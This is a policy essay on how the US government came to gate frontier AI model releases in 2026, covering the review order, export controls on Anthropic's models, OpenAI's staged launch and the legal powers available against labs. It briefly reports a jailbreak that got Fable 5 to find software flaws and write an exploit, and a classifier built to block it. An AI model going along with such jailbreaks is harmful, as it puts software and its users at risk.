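Intelligence agencies have an additional conflict of interest. The June order has the National Security Agency determine which models count as covered frontier models. That agency protects US government networks but also spies on foreign ones. If a model under review discovered a flaw in widely used software, the agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for espionage rather than have it fixed. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to help find and repair such flaws, but the agency could still be tempted to withhold them.

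A passage of the order quoted by California Insider makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. These include limits on use and disclosure, so the drafters clearly saw the problem, but someone still has to decide what is appropriate. Axios reported that administration officials from more than one office would take part in the review. This could make it harder for a single official to abuse the process, but it would also give more people access to the lab's secrets.

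Inspectors would have much less scope for abuse if the law made it a crime to use what they learn for anything except the review. The access logs in the August framework could help enforce this, provided someone outside the agency reads them.

### A mandate that grows after each incident

Officials who approve models have more reason to be strict than lenient, because everyone will ask why they let a harmful model through, but few people will ever know what they missed if a useful and harmless one is held back. Each incident therefore creates pressure for a lower review threshold or an extra check, and it's easier to add these to an existing agency's powers than to create a new agency. An accident during internal use would be an obvious reason to extend the approval requirement from release to work inside the lab. Stout says the voluntary US process, which combines classified benchmarks with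 final federal determinations, is "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later".

Loesel's main example is China, where in 2022 the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it also required public generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register before deployment. Regulators then started to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values". This is good evidence that a registry can become a licensing system, but it is weaker evidence about the United States, because the Chinese government faces no independent courts or opposition parties that could stop it.

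The American mandate shrank before it took effect. The June order was a scaled-back version of a draft that the president withdrew, according to the Hoover Institution. The government also cut the planned access period from 90 days to 30 to reassure the industry, according to press reports cited by Just Security.

Stout warns that a security measure can end up protecting established companies and slowing innovation. Stout cites export controls on encryption and the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for encryption hardware to which officials would hold spare keys. But the government abandoned Clipper after strong opposition, so the example also shows that such a plan can be stopped. A mandate is less likely to grow if each extension needs new consent from a legislature or from companies that are able to refuse.

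### Labs that comply in advance

A lab that fears a hold may try to please officials before they ask for anything. Suppose the lab in the bargaining example sees a one-in-ten chance that a research project will annoy officials enough to bring a 30-day hold. That risk has an expected cost of $60 million, so the lab will be tempted to drop the project if it's worth less than that. Officials might never have heard of the project, and a court would have no order to review.

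Vague rules encourage this kind of caution. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in late June that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a lab had to do before broadly releasing a model as capable as Mythos. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* adds that the benchmark is classified, so a lab can find out whether the review covers its model only by talking to the government. It also quotes the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment that labs would probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". Just Security reported that the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

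Clear cases of labs complying in advance are hard to find, because labs don't announce the projects they drop to avoid trouble. The Center for American Progress says it is "certain" that OpenAI took note of the export controls on Anthropic before it limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. That seems likely, but OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit, so it was responding to a request rather than complying in advance. Compliance in advance should be less common when a lab can tell beforehand that it has met the rules, or when another lab has refused a demand and still got approval.

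### A bargain that can run both ways

Labs can gain as well as lose from these arrangements, so state control and regulatory capture are hard to separate in practice. Just Security uses the term "chokepoint state" for a government that controls access to crucial parts of a market so that it can reward allies and punish enemies. The June order invokes no statute, so the White House needs the leading labs to cooperate. In return, labs get official status as responsible companies and some protection from competitors. They also help write the rules, since the order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. On the day of the order, OpenAI published a policy paper, and one of its executives told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations.

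Stout has a similar concern about incumbents, but starts by questioning whether the review is needed. Models seem to improve gradually at finding software flaws, so each release may add less risk than the order implies. The review could then become a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies can get through. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules. RUSI expects early-access status to help some labs win government contracts.

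The scope of the August framework counts against the incumbency argument. Axios reported that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it too. Smaller developers would then avoid the cost of a review, although they would have no influence over the rules. Requiring approval for internal development would probably be hardest on a lab that had just crossed the threshold, because it would have to meet the same demands as the largest companies with far less money.

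A lab and the government could capture each other. The lab might help officials set a threshold that keeps out new competitors and, in return, let the officials influence its choice of customers. But the government can change its terms later, once the lab relies on the arrangement and would find it hard to leave.

### Can the labs resist?

Frontier labs may be able to resist such pressure, because they have money, lawyers and a public voice. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, it said publicly that this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there.

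The government also needs the labs. An earlier article in Just Security described the government as dependent on a company it was openly at odds with. *The Cognitive Revolution's Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports Ball's view that frontier labs are a new centre of political and economic power, comparable to the first modern financial institutions. The shorter review period in the June order suggests that the labs can use this power to influence a rule, at least while it is still a draft.

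AI companies are in a weaker position when they are waiting for a particular approval. Every day of resistance costs the lab in the example $20 million, and a court victory on the 31st day would come too late to prevent the damage. OpenAI objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 but complied with them, and the administration cleared a broad launch within two weeks. For most companies, complying and accepting a short delay is better than a long lawsuit.

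Complaining publicly about a government hold is also less useful when the model is secret, because the lab would have to reveal that the model exists, and perhaps what it can do. A lab that favours regulation would have the further difficulty of explaining why a particular hold was an abuse when the public couldn't see the evidence. Anthropic, for example, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes.

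Labs also can't count on each other, since each one gains customers when the government holds back a competitor's model. RUSI observes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and sought their own deals. It proposes a shared standard for government access, which would make the pressure easier to resist, though it wouldn't remove it. If all the labs knew what the government was entitled to ask for, a lab could refuse an extra demand with less fear that a competitor had already agreed to it.

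## Did the voluntary US review of 2026 become a licence?

In April 2026 the Trump administration objected to one lab's plan to take on more customers. By December it had agreed safety deadlines with six companies, all without a new law from Congress. Officials insisted that their review of new models was voluntary. A licence is normally a permission required by law before doing something, with a penalty for acting without it. Whether the review was really voluntary depends on what legal force each step had, how the labs responded, and whether the dangers officials named explain their actions.

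### April: an objection to more customers

On 7 April Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave it, through Project Glasswing, to companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco to test against their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Later that month Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120 organizations. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

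The objection was not binding, and Anthropic declined to comment on it. The reported reasons were security and computing capacity. Security is a safety reason, since each new organization with access is another place from which someone could misuse the model, but computing capacity is about who gets served. The administration was also preparing a way for federal agencies to use Mythos despite the Pentagon's supply-chain label, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. So it had its own interest in how Anthropic allocated scarce access to the model, apart from any danger.

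### June: an order that disclaims licensing

Some officials wanted a stricter system. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). But in May Trump called off the signing of a draft order hours before the ceremony because he worried it could slow American companies in their race with China. Even that draft was largely voluntary, according to Gizmodo, which obtained a copy.

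On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives several agencies 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. They must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A lab may ask whether a model under development qualifies and, if the model does, may offer the government up to 30 days of early access. The benchmark doesn't measure help with biological weapons or the risk of losing control of a model.

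The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision. The 30 days also cover only the period before release to trusted partners, so the whole process before public release could take much longer than a month.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Agencies therefore can't use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but Section 3(c) doesn't stop them from requiring one under another law, and Section 5 leaves their existing legal powers untouched. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a lab that felt coerced couldn't sue under Section 3(c).

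The order had no legal force for the labs, since it gave instructions to agencies and set no penalty for companies that stayed away. The biggest companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in doing so, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The concern about cyberattacks was also credible. By Anthropic's count, Mythos had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software within two months.

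### Ten days later: export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

This legally required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters' account of the letter in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The department relied on existing export-control law, though many lawyers doubted that it could cover remote access to a model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real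 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

It's hard to say exactly what danger the government was responding to, because officials gave several answers. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported an administration official's statement that another company had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a further concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

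All of these are security reasons, but the jailbreak was weak evidence of a special danger. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting its position.

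The case about foreign spies is stronger. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country on that basis. A rule aimed at Russian and Chinese intelligence services didn't need to cover, for example, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

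The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration sent the letter because Anthropic had not agreed to its request to pause the release. Both could be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report. Neither version fits a voluntary review very well. In the official's version, the government made its request compulsory when Anthropic turned it down, and in the other, Anthropic had cooperated fully and got no protection from doing so.

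Some people suspected that the controls were retaliation against Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, but that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic's models. The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial, though. The government ended the controls within three weeks, and during that time it also restricted OpenAI, which had no such dispute with it.

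### How the controls ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For the four days between the two steps, the government decided by name who could use a private company's product.

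On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. He explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That word doesn't fit a fixed jailbreak well, because a model can be secure without serving a particular country's interests.

One of Anthropic's two kinds of concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained it to block Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, which also made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often. The classifier addressed only the danger that officials had raised.

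Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It would set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and create teams to work on shared priorities. These promises have no end date, and extra computing power for government research doesn't fix a jailbreak. The government may not have demanded them, since Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing and partly as its own proposals. But Anthropic announced them on the day the controls ended, and a company trying to get out of an order would find it hard to refuse the government's requests.

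Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, which seems fair. The official who defended the controls had said the models must stay offline until the government's own security improved, and nobody has since said whether it did.

### OpenAI's limited preview

By 25 June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

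The request had no legal force, but OpenAI agreed to it. It launched the model the next day for around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Even so, OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

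The stated reason was again safety. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests were somewhat reassuring. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had been ready to launch it to everyone. Still, the government treated two models of similar ability similarly, which makes the safety explanation more believable than it would be if only Anthropic had been affected.

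The Center for American Progress believes the export controls on Anthropic influenced OpenAI, and they may well have. But Axios's source said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before those controls.

On 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI now had a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). CAISI had run more tests, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched GPT 5.6 publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had given approval, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that each company alone chooses when to release a model and how widely.

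The official's statement was legally correct, since OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any rule. But it describes what happened poorly, because Altman had said publicly that OpenAI was holding back a planned open launch at the government's request. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but Section 3(c) only declines to authorize it.

The government's role extended beyond these two launches. Constantin reported that by mid-July it was controlling the early-access lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme.

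### A framework that only participants can read

Lutnick's letters and the request to OpenAI were improvised. The framework that the June order required agencies to design should have replaced them with a regular procedure. On 3 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, the White House said that it had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

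The administration didn't publish the result. The June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, an official said that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Senate Democrats were meanwhile complaining that the administration's AI policy was unpredictable (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

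Companies may legally ignore the framework, but a lab that watched the events of June might not feel free to. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is limited to safety, which dangers allow the government to ask for a delay, or whether the government has to answer by the end of the 30 days.

The review is meant to improve safety, but it could delay testing by allied governments, which is some of the best independent testing. Anthropic had Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Under the June order, the US government gets its 30 days before any "other trusted partners" see a model. Read literally, this could make British testers wait. In August, reporters couldn't find out whether foreign governments would qualify as partners at all, and in October Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the open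 questions.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration turned from model releases to how labs manage safety. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four commitments and no dates. A White House task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, took over the follow-up. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). These subjects span a much wider range of dangers than the June order covered.

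The deadlines for the companies' pledges were announced on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

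The White House published these commitments in a post on X, which suggests they have little legal force. They are still closer to ordinary oversight than anything the government did in June, because they are public, all six companies get the same dates, and no official decides whether a model may go ahead. People who fear state control might worry that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force, since an intelligence chief has much the same conflict of interest as the NSA. Three days after the June order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

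### Was it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, the vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in an article for the center that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step created one. The administration set the standards, chose who got early access and decided when companies could release their models. The export controls were then an implicit threat to every later lab. Conner doesn't claim that the government should have left Mythos alone, and he allows that the controls may have been legitimate and that another president might have imposed them. He objects that Trump acted without explicit authority from Congress, in near-total secrecy and with a record of punishing opponents.

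Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, usually disagrees with people like Conner about regulation. When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary system of preapproval. On 26 June, in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that events had proved him right. His prediction deserves some credit because he made it before the export controls. But the Commerce Department imposed the controls using powers it already had, and could have done so without the order. The events in June showed that a lab needs the government's goodwill, which is slightly different from Ball's point about the order.

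Other readers of the order thought it sensible or too timid. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics broadly approved of it, with the reservations about later misuse described earlier. The Just Security article that reports Hassett's remark calls the benchmark a sturdy foundation, because whether a model can exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question. But it objects that a voluntary review can't bind an unwilling developer. That was true of the order, though the government did bind one just over a week later.

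The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also said the order stopped short of formal licensing. It warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It wrote this in July, after the export controls, and suggested that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models might affect companies' compliance.

The administration describes the process as voluntary, quick and good for the country. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had made sure the order avoided licensing, which he thought would lead to regulatory capture by the biggest labs. After the partial release of Mythos 5, a Commerce Department spokesman took credit for protecting both security and American leadership in AI "in just two weeks".

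Speed counts in the administration's favour. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and OpenAI launched publicly 13 days after the preview. A lab might wait longer in a well-run statutory system. But the claim that nobody needed permission is false, because for those 18 days Anthropic needed what the government itself called a licence.

The United States arguably had a licensing system for two labs for a few weeks. The licence was a legal requirement for Anthropic and a practical one for OpenAI. The evidence since August is too thin to show whether this continued. If a lab declined the review, launched a Mythos-class model and faced no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the review is now voluntary. In June, by the administration's own account, a lab that turned down a request did face consequences.

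### Did any of it reach work inside the labs?

Most of these measures concerned who could have a finished model. A few also touched what labs do internally:

| Measure | Binding? | Effect inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| White House objection, April | No | None known |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | A lab may ask about a model still under development |
| Export controls, 12 June | Yes | Foreign employees lost access to two models |
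| GPT-5.6 request | No | None known |
| August framework | No | Possible limits on staff access during the review |
| Accord and December deadlines | No | Safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board reviews |

The export controls are the only binding measure in the table, and they restricted internal use. Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't legally use Mythos 5 for two weeks, or Fable 5 for 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such controls can also cover internal tools if a company's systems automatically send foreign employees' requests to a restricted model. Mayer Brown thought that the controls, read broadly, might require a lab to get licences for the foreign staff who build and maintain its AI infrastructure. A government that used this power against a lab with many foreign researchers could slow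 the lab's research considerably.

It still wasn't an approval requirement for internal deployment. Anthropic had finished and released both models before the letter arrived, and the restriction depended on an employee's nationality, not on how the employee used the model. An American at Anthropic could legally have used Mythos 5 to help build its successor throughout June, which suggests that the restriction wasn't meant to stop research automation.

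The August framework is harder to classify because its text is unpublished, and without it the limit on employees' access that Axios reported is ambiguous. If the limit applies to the lab's employees, the framework could interrupt internal use, although only for labs that agree to take part and probably only late in a model's development. But the limit could also apply to government employees, since the June order requires protections against insider risk when the government handles a lab's model, and secure storage and access logs would fit that purpose just as well.

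No American measure of 2026 is known to have required a lab to get consent before training a model, using it internally or letting it automate research. The disclaimer in the June order mentions development as well as release. The accord comes closest to addressing the concerns about internal work, but it includes no approval step.

The events of June show that a government needs little legal authority to influence a lab. One government letter cut off all users of one product within hours, and a request alone was enough to delay another. Labs would probably comply just as readily with requests about internal models, at least while they have releases waiting that officials could delay.

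They are much weaker evidence of how a carefully written approval law would work. In June the government had no published list of dangers, no deadline for a decision and no duty to explain it. Anthropic objected to this, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) asked instead for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bad features of the episode may come from the lack of a statute rather than from the power to stop a model. No one has shown that officials used the controls to change a model's political views or to favour a competitor, the abuses that critics fear most.

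The June controls also ended under conditions that wouldn't exist if the government held back an internal model. Fable 5 had a huge number of users, who noticed at once when they lost access. Security experts could compare the alleged jailbreak with what other models did, European officials complained about their dependence on Washington, and one customer sued. If the Commerce Department had instead stopped Anthropic's staff from using a model that nobody outside had heard of, the model would have had no customers who could sue, and outside experts couldn't have tested it.

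## What could the US government already do to a lab without a new law?

The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 using a law that Congress passed in 2018, and officials could use several other existing laws against a lab. A new approval power matters only for what it would add to these. The existing powers are broad, but Congress wrote most of them with factories, foreign buyers and military suppliers in mind, and they are poorly suited to a lab's internal research.

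### Why the president needs a statute

The Constitution doesn't give the president a general power to take over companies. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a strike was about to close most American steel mills, and President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize the mills and keep them running. Truman cited no particular statute, only his general powers as president and commander in chief. The steel companies sued, and in less than two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

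Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supplied it. Lawyers now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, under which the president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization, uncertain power when Congress has been silent, and the least power when acting against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the last position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

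Two statutes allowed some seizures in 1952, but Truman's lawyers admitted that the government hadn't met their conditions. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which the government considered too slow for the crisis. Congress let Title II's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who seized a lab today on general grounds of national security would therefore have an even weaker case than Truman.

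*Youngstown* protects a lab much less when the president can point to a vaguely worded statute, because the argument is then about what the statute means. In such cases courts can apply the newer major questions doctrine, under which they are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

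These are the main powers a government could try to use:

| Power | Legal basis | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders and allocation | Defense Production Act of 1950, Title I | Putting government orders first, compelling companies to accept contracts, directing supplies |
| Information demands | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Requiring companies to report on their work |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Requiring a licence before technology reaches foreign countries or people |
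| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Blocking dealings that involve a foreign interest |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Excluding a supplier from certain government purchases |
| Secrecy | Executive Order 13526, Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Restricting who may see or publish information |
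| Procurement terms | Procurement law and the contract itself | Setting conditions for selling to the government |
| Equity stakes and golden shares | Spending laws, or review of a foreign investment | Acquiring shares or vetoes by agreement |
| Compulsory purchase | The Fifth Amendment, plus a statute for the type of property | Taking property in return for fair payment |

### The Defense Production Act

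Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two powers. The first, priority, lets the government go to the front of the queue for a service that a lab sells to everyone else, and agencies regularly use it to buy military goods and software. The second is broader. The president can force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks national defence requires. Presidents used this power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but they have otherwise used it so little that nobody knows exactly where its limits are.

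Whether Title I covers an unreleased model probably depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. A company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A lab could argue that it doesn't supply a model it has never sold.

An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks like a new product, and that forcing a lab to remove a model's safety training might violate the First Amendment by making the lab express values it rejects. The government could point to the Act's text, which defines "services" to include developing critical technology. The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law.

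Allocation might let the government affect internal work indirectly. If "facilities" includes data centres, an order could assign most of a lab's computing power to military work or outside customers, leaving little for training new models. This would resemble the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposed, but without new legislation. No president has tried it. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that, to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market.

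The Defense Production Act's least coercive power has come closest to covering internal development. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used Title VII of the Act to require AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and how they protected model weights. The requirement covered models long before release, but it didn't let the government stop the work. Republicans called it overreach, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

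Most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date from 30 September, and the bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August. The new condition might not restrain a president much, since presidents often declare national emergencies.

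### Powers over foreign people and foreign money

Export controls are the existing power most like a permit for internal use. Under the 2018 Act and its regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside a US office. This is how the June order applied to Anthropic's own staff. Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

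Export controls restrict who may have the technology and where it may go. They could slow a lab that relies on foreign researchers, but the government can't use them to make a lab get consent for a training run by American staff on American computers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Act could affect a lab's foreign customers, investors or cloud providers. For example, the president might be able to cut off a lab's funding from a Gulf state. The Act is poorly suited to the danger of a lab losing control of its own model, because that threat originates in the United States. It also exempts "informational materials", and judges blocked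 a ban on TikTok in 2020 partly for that reason. The Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under the same Act, so a president who stretched it to cover domestic AI research could expect skepticism from the courts.

### Contracts and blacklists

The government can set terms for anything it buys. When a lab builds a special version of a model for the military, the contract can specify how the model should behave, which staff may work on it and where its computers must be. Classified work adds background checks and limits on foreign influence over the company. These requirements can affect training and research. The main limit is that a lab may decline the contract, although declining is harder once the lab depends on the income.

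A supply-chain-risk designation excludes a supplier that the government considers dangerous. Under section 3252 of Title 10, the defense secretary may keep a company out of certain sensitive military information systems because of a risk that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. The excluded company gets no advance notice and very limited court review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a similar power in section 4713 of Title 41.

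The two laws let the government refuse to buy a product, or bar government contractors from using it in government systems. Neither law covers a lab's research, and a lab without government customers could mostly ignore them.

### Secrecy

Classifying a lab's research would let the government decide who could work on it, but the government generally can't classify private work. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, which excludes a lab's ordinary research. The exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even if a private person worked it out alone. Extending that rule to methods for training AI would take a new law.

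The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application if publication would harm national security. A secrecy order lasts up to a year and can be renewed, and the inventor may claim compensation. A lab can avoid such an order by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Requiring approval for internal work could weaken this protection, because agencies would produce their own test results and reports about unreleased models, and the government can classify its own documents.

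### Shares, vetoes and compulsory purchase

No general law lets the government demand shares in a company, so it has to buy them or bargain for them. It got its 10% stake in Intel largely by converting promised grants into shares. In 2025 the Pentagon also used Title III of the Defense Production Act, which funds the expansion of industrial capacity, to buy into the rare-earth company MP Materials. Much more money could soon be available for such deals, as the Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act in the 2027 fiscal year, though mostly for areas such as minerals, chemicals and munitions. But a lab that can raise money privately has little reason to accept an offer.

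A golden share gives the government a veto over certain company decisions without giving it much of the company. The government obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when Nippon Steel needed national security clearance to buy it. The terms let the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. This is the clearest existing example of the government using its power to approve a deal to gain control over a company's later decisions. But the clearance law applies only to foreign investments, so a lab that avoids significant foreign investors doesn't need clearance.

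Compulsory purchase would be the most drastic step. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, but officials need a statute that covers the property. Such statutes exist for land and buildings, but there is no obvious one for model weights. A section of the 1948 military draft law still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces, but it applies to orders for "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether a model is either. The government also couldn't force the lab's researchers to stay.

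### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

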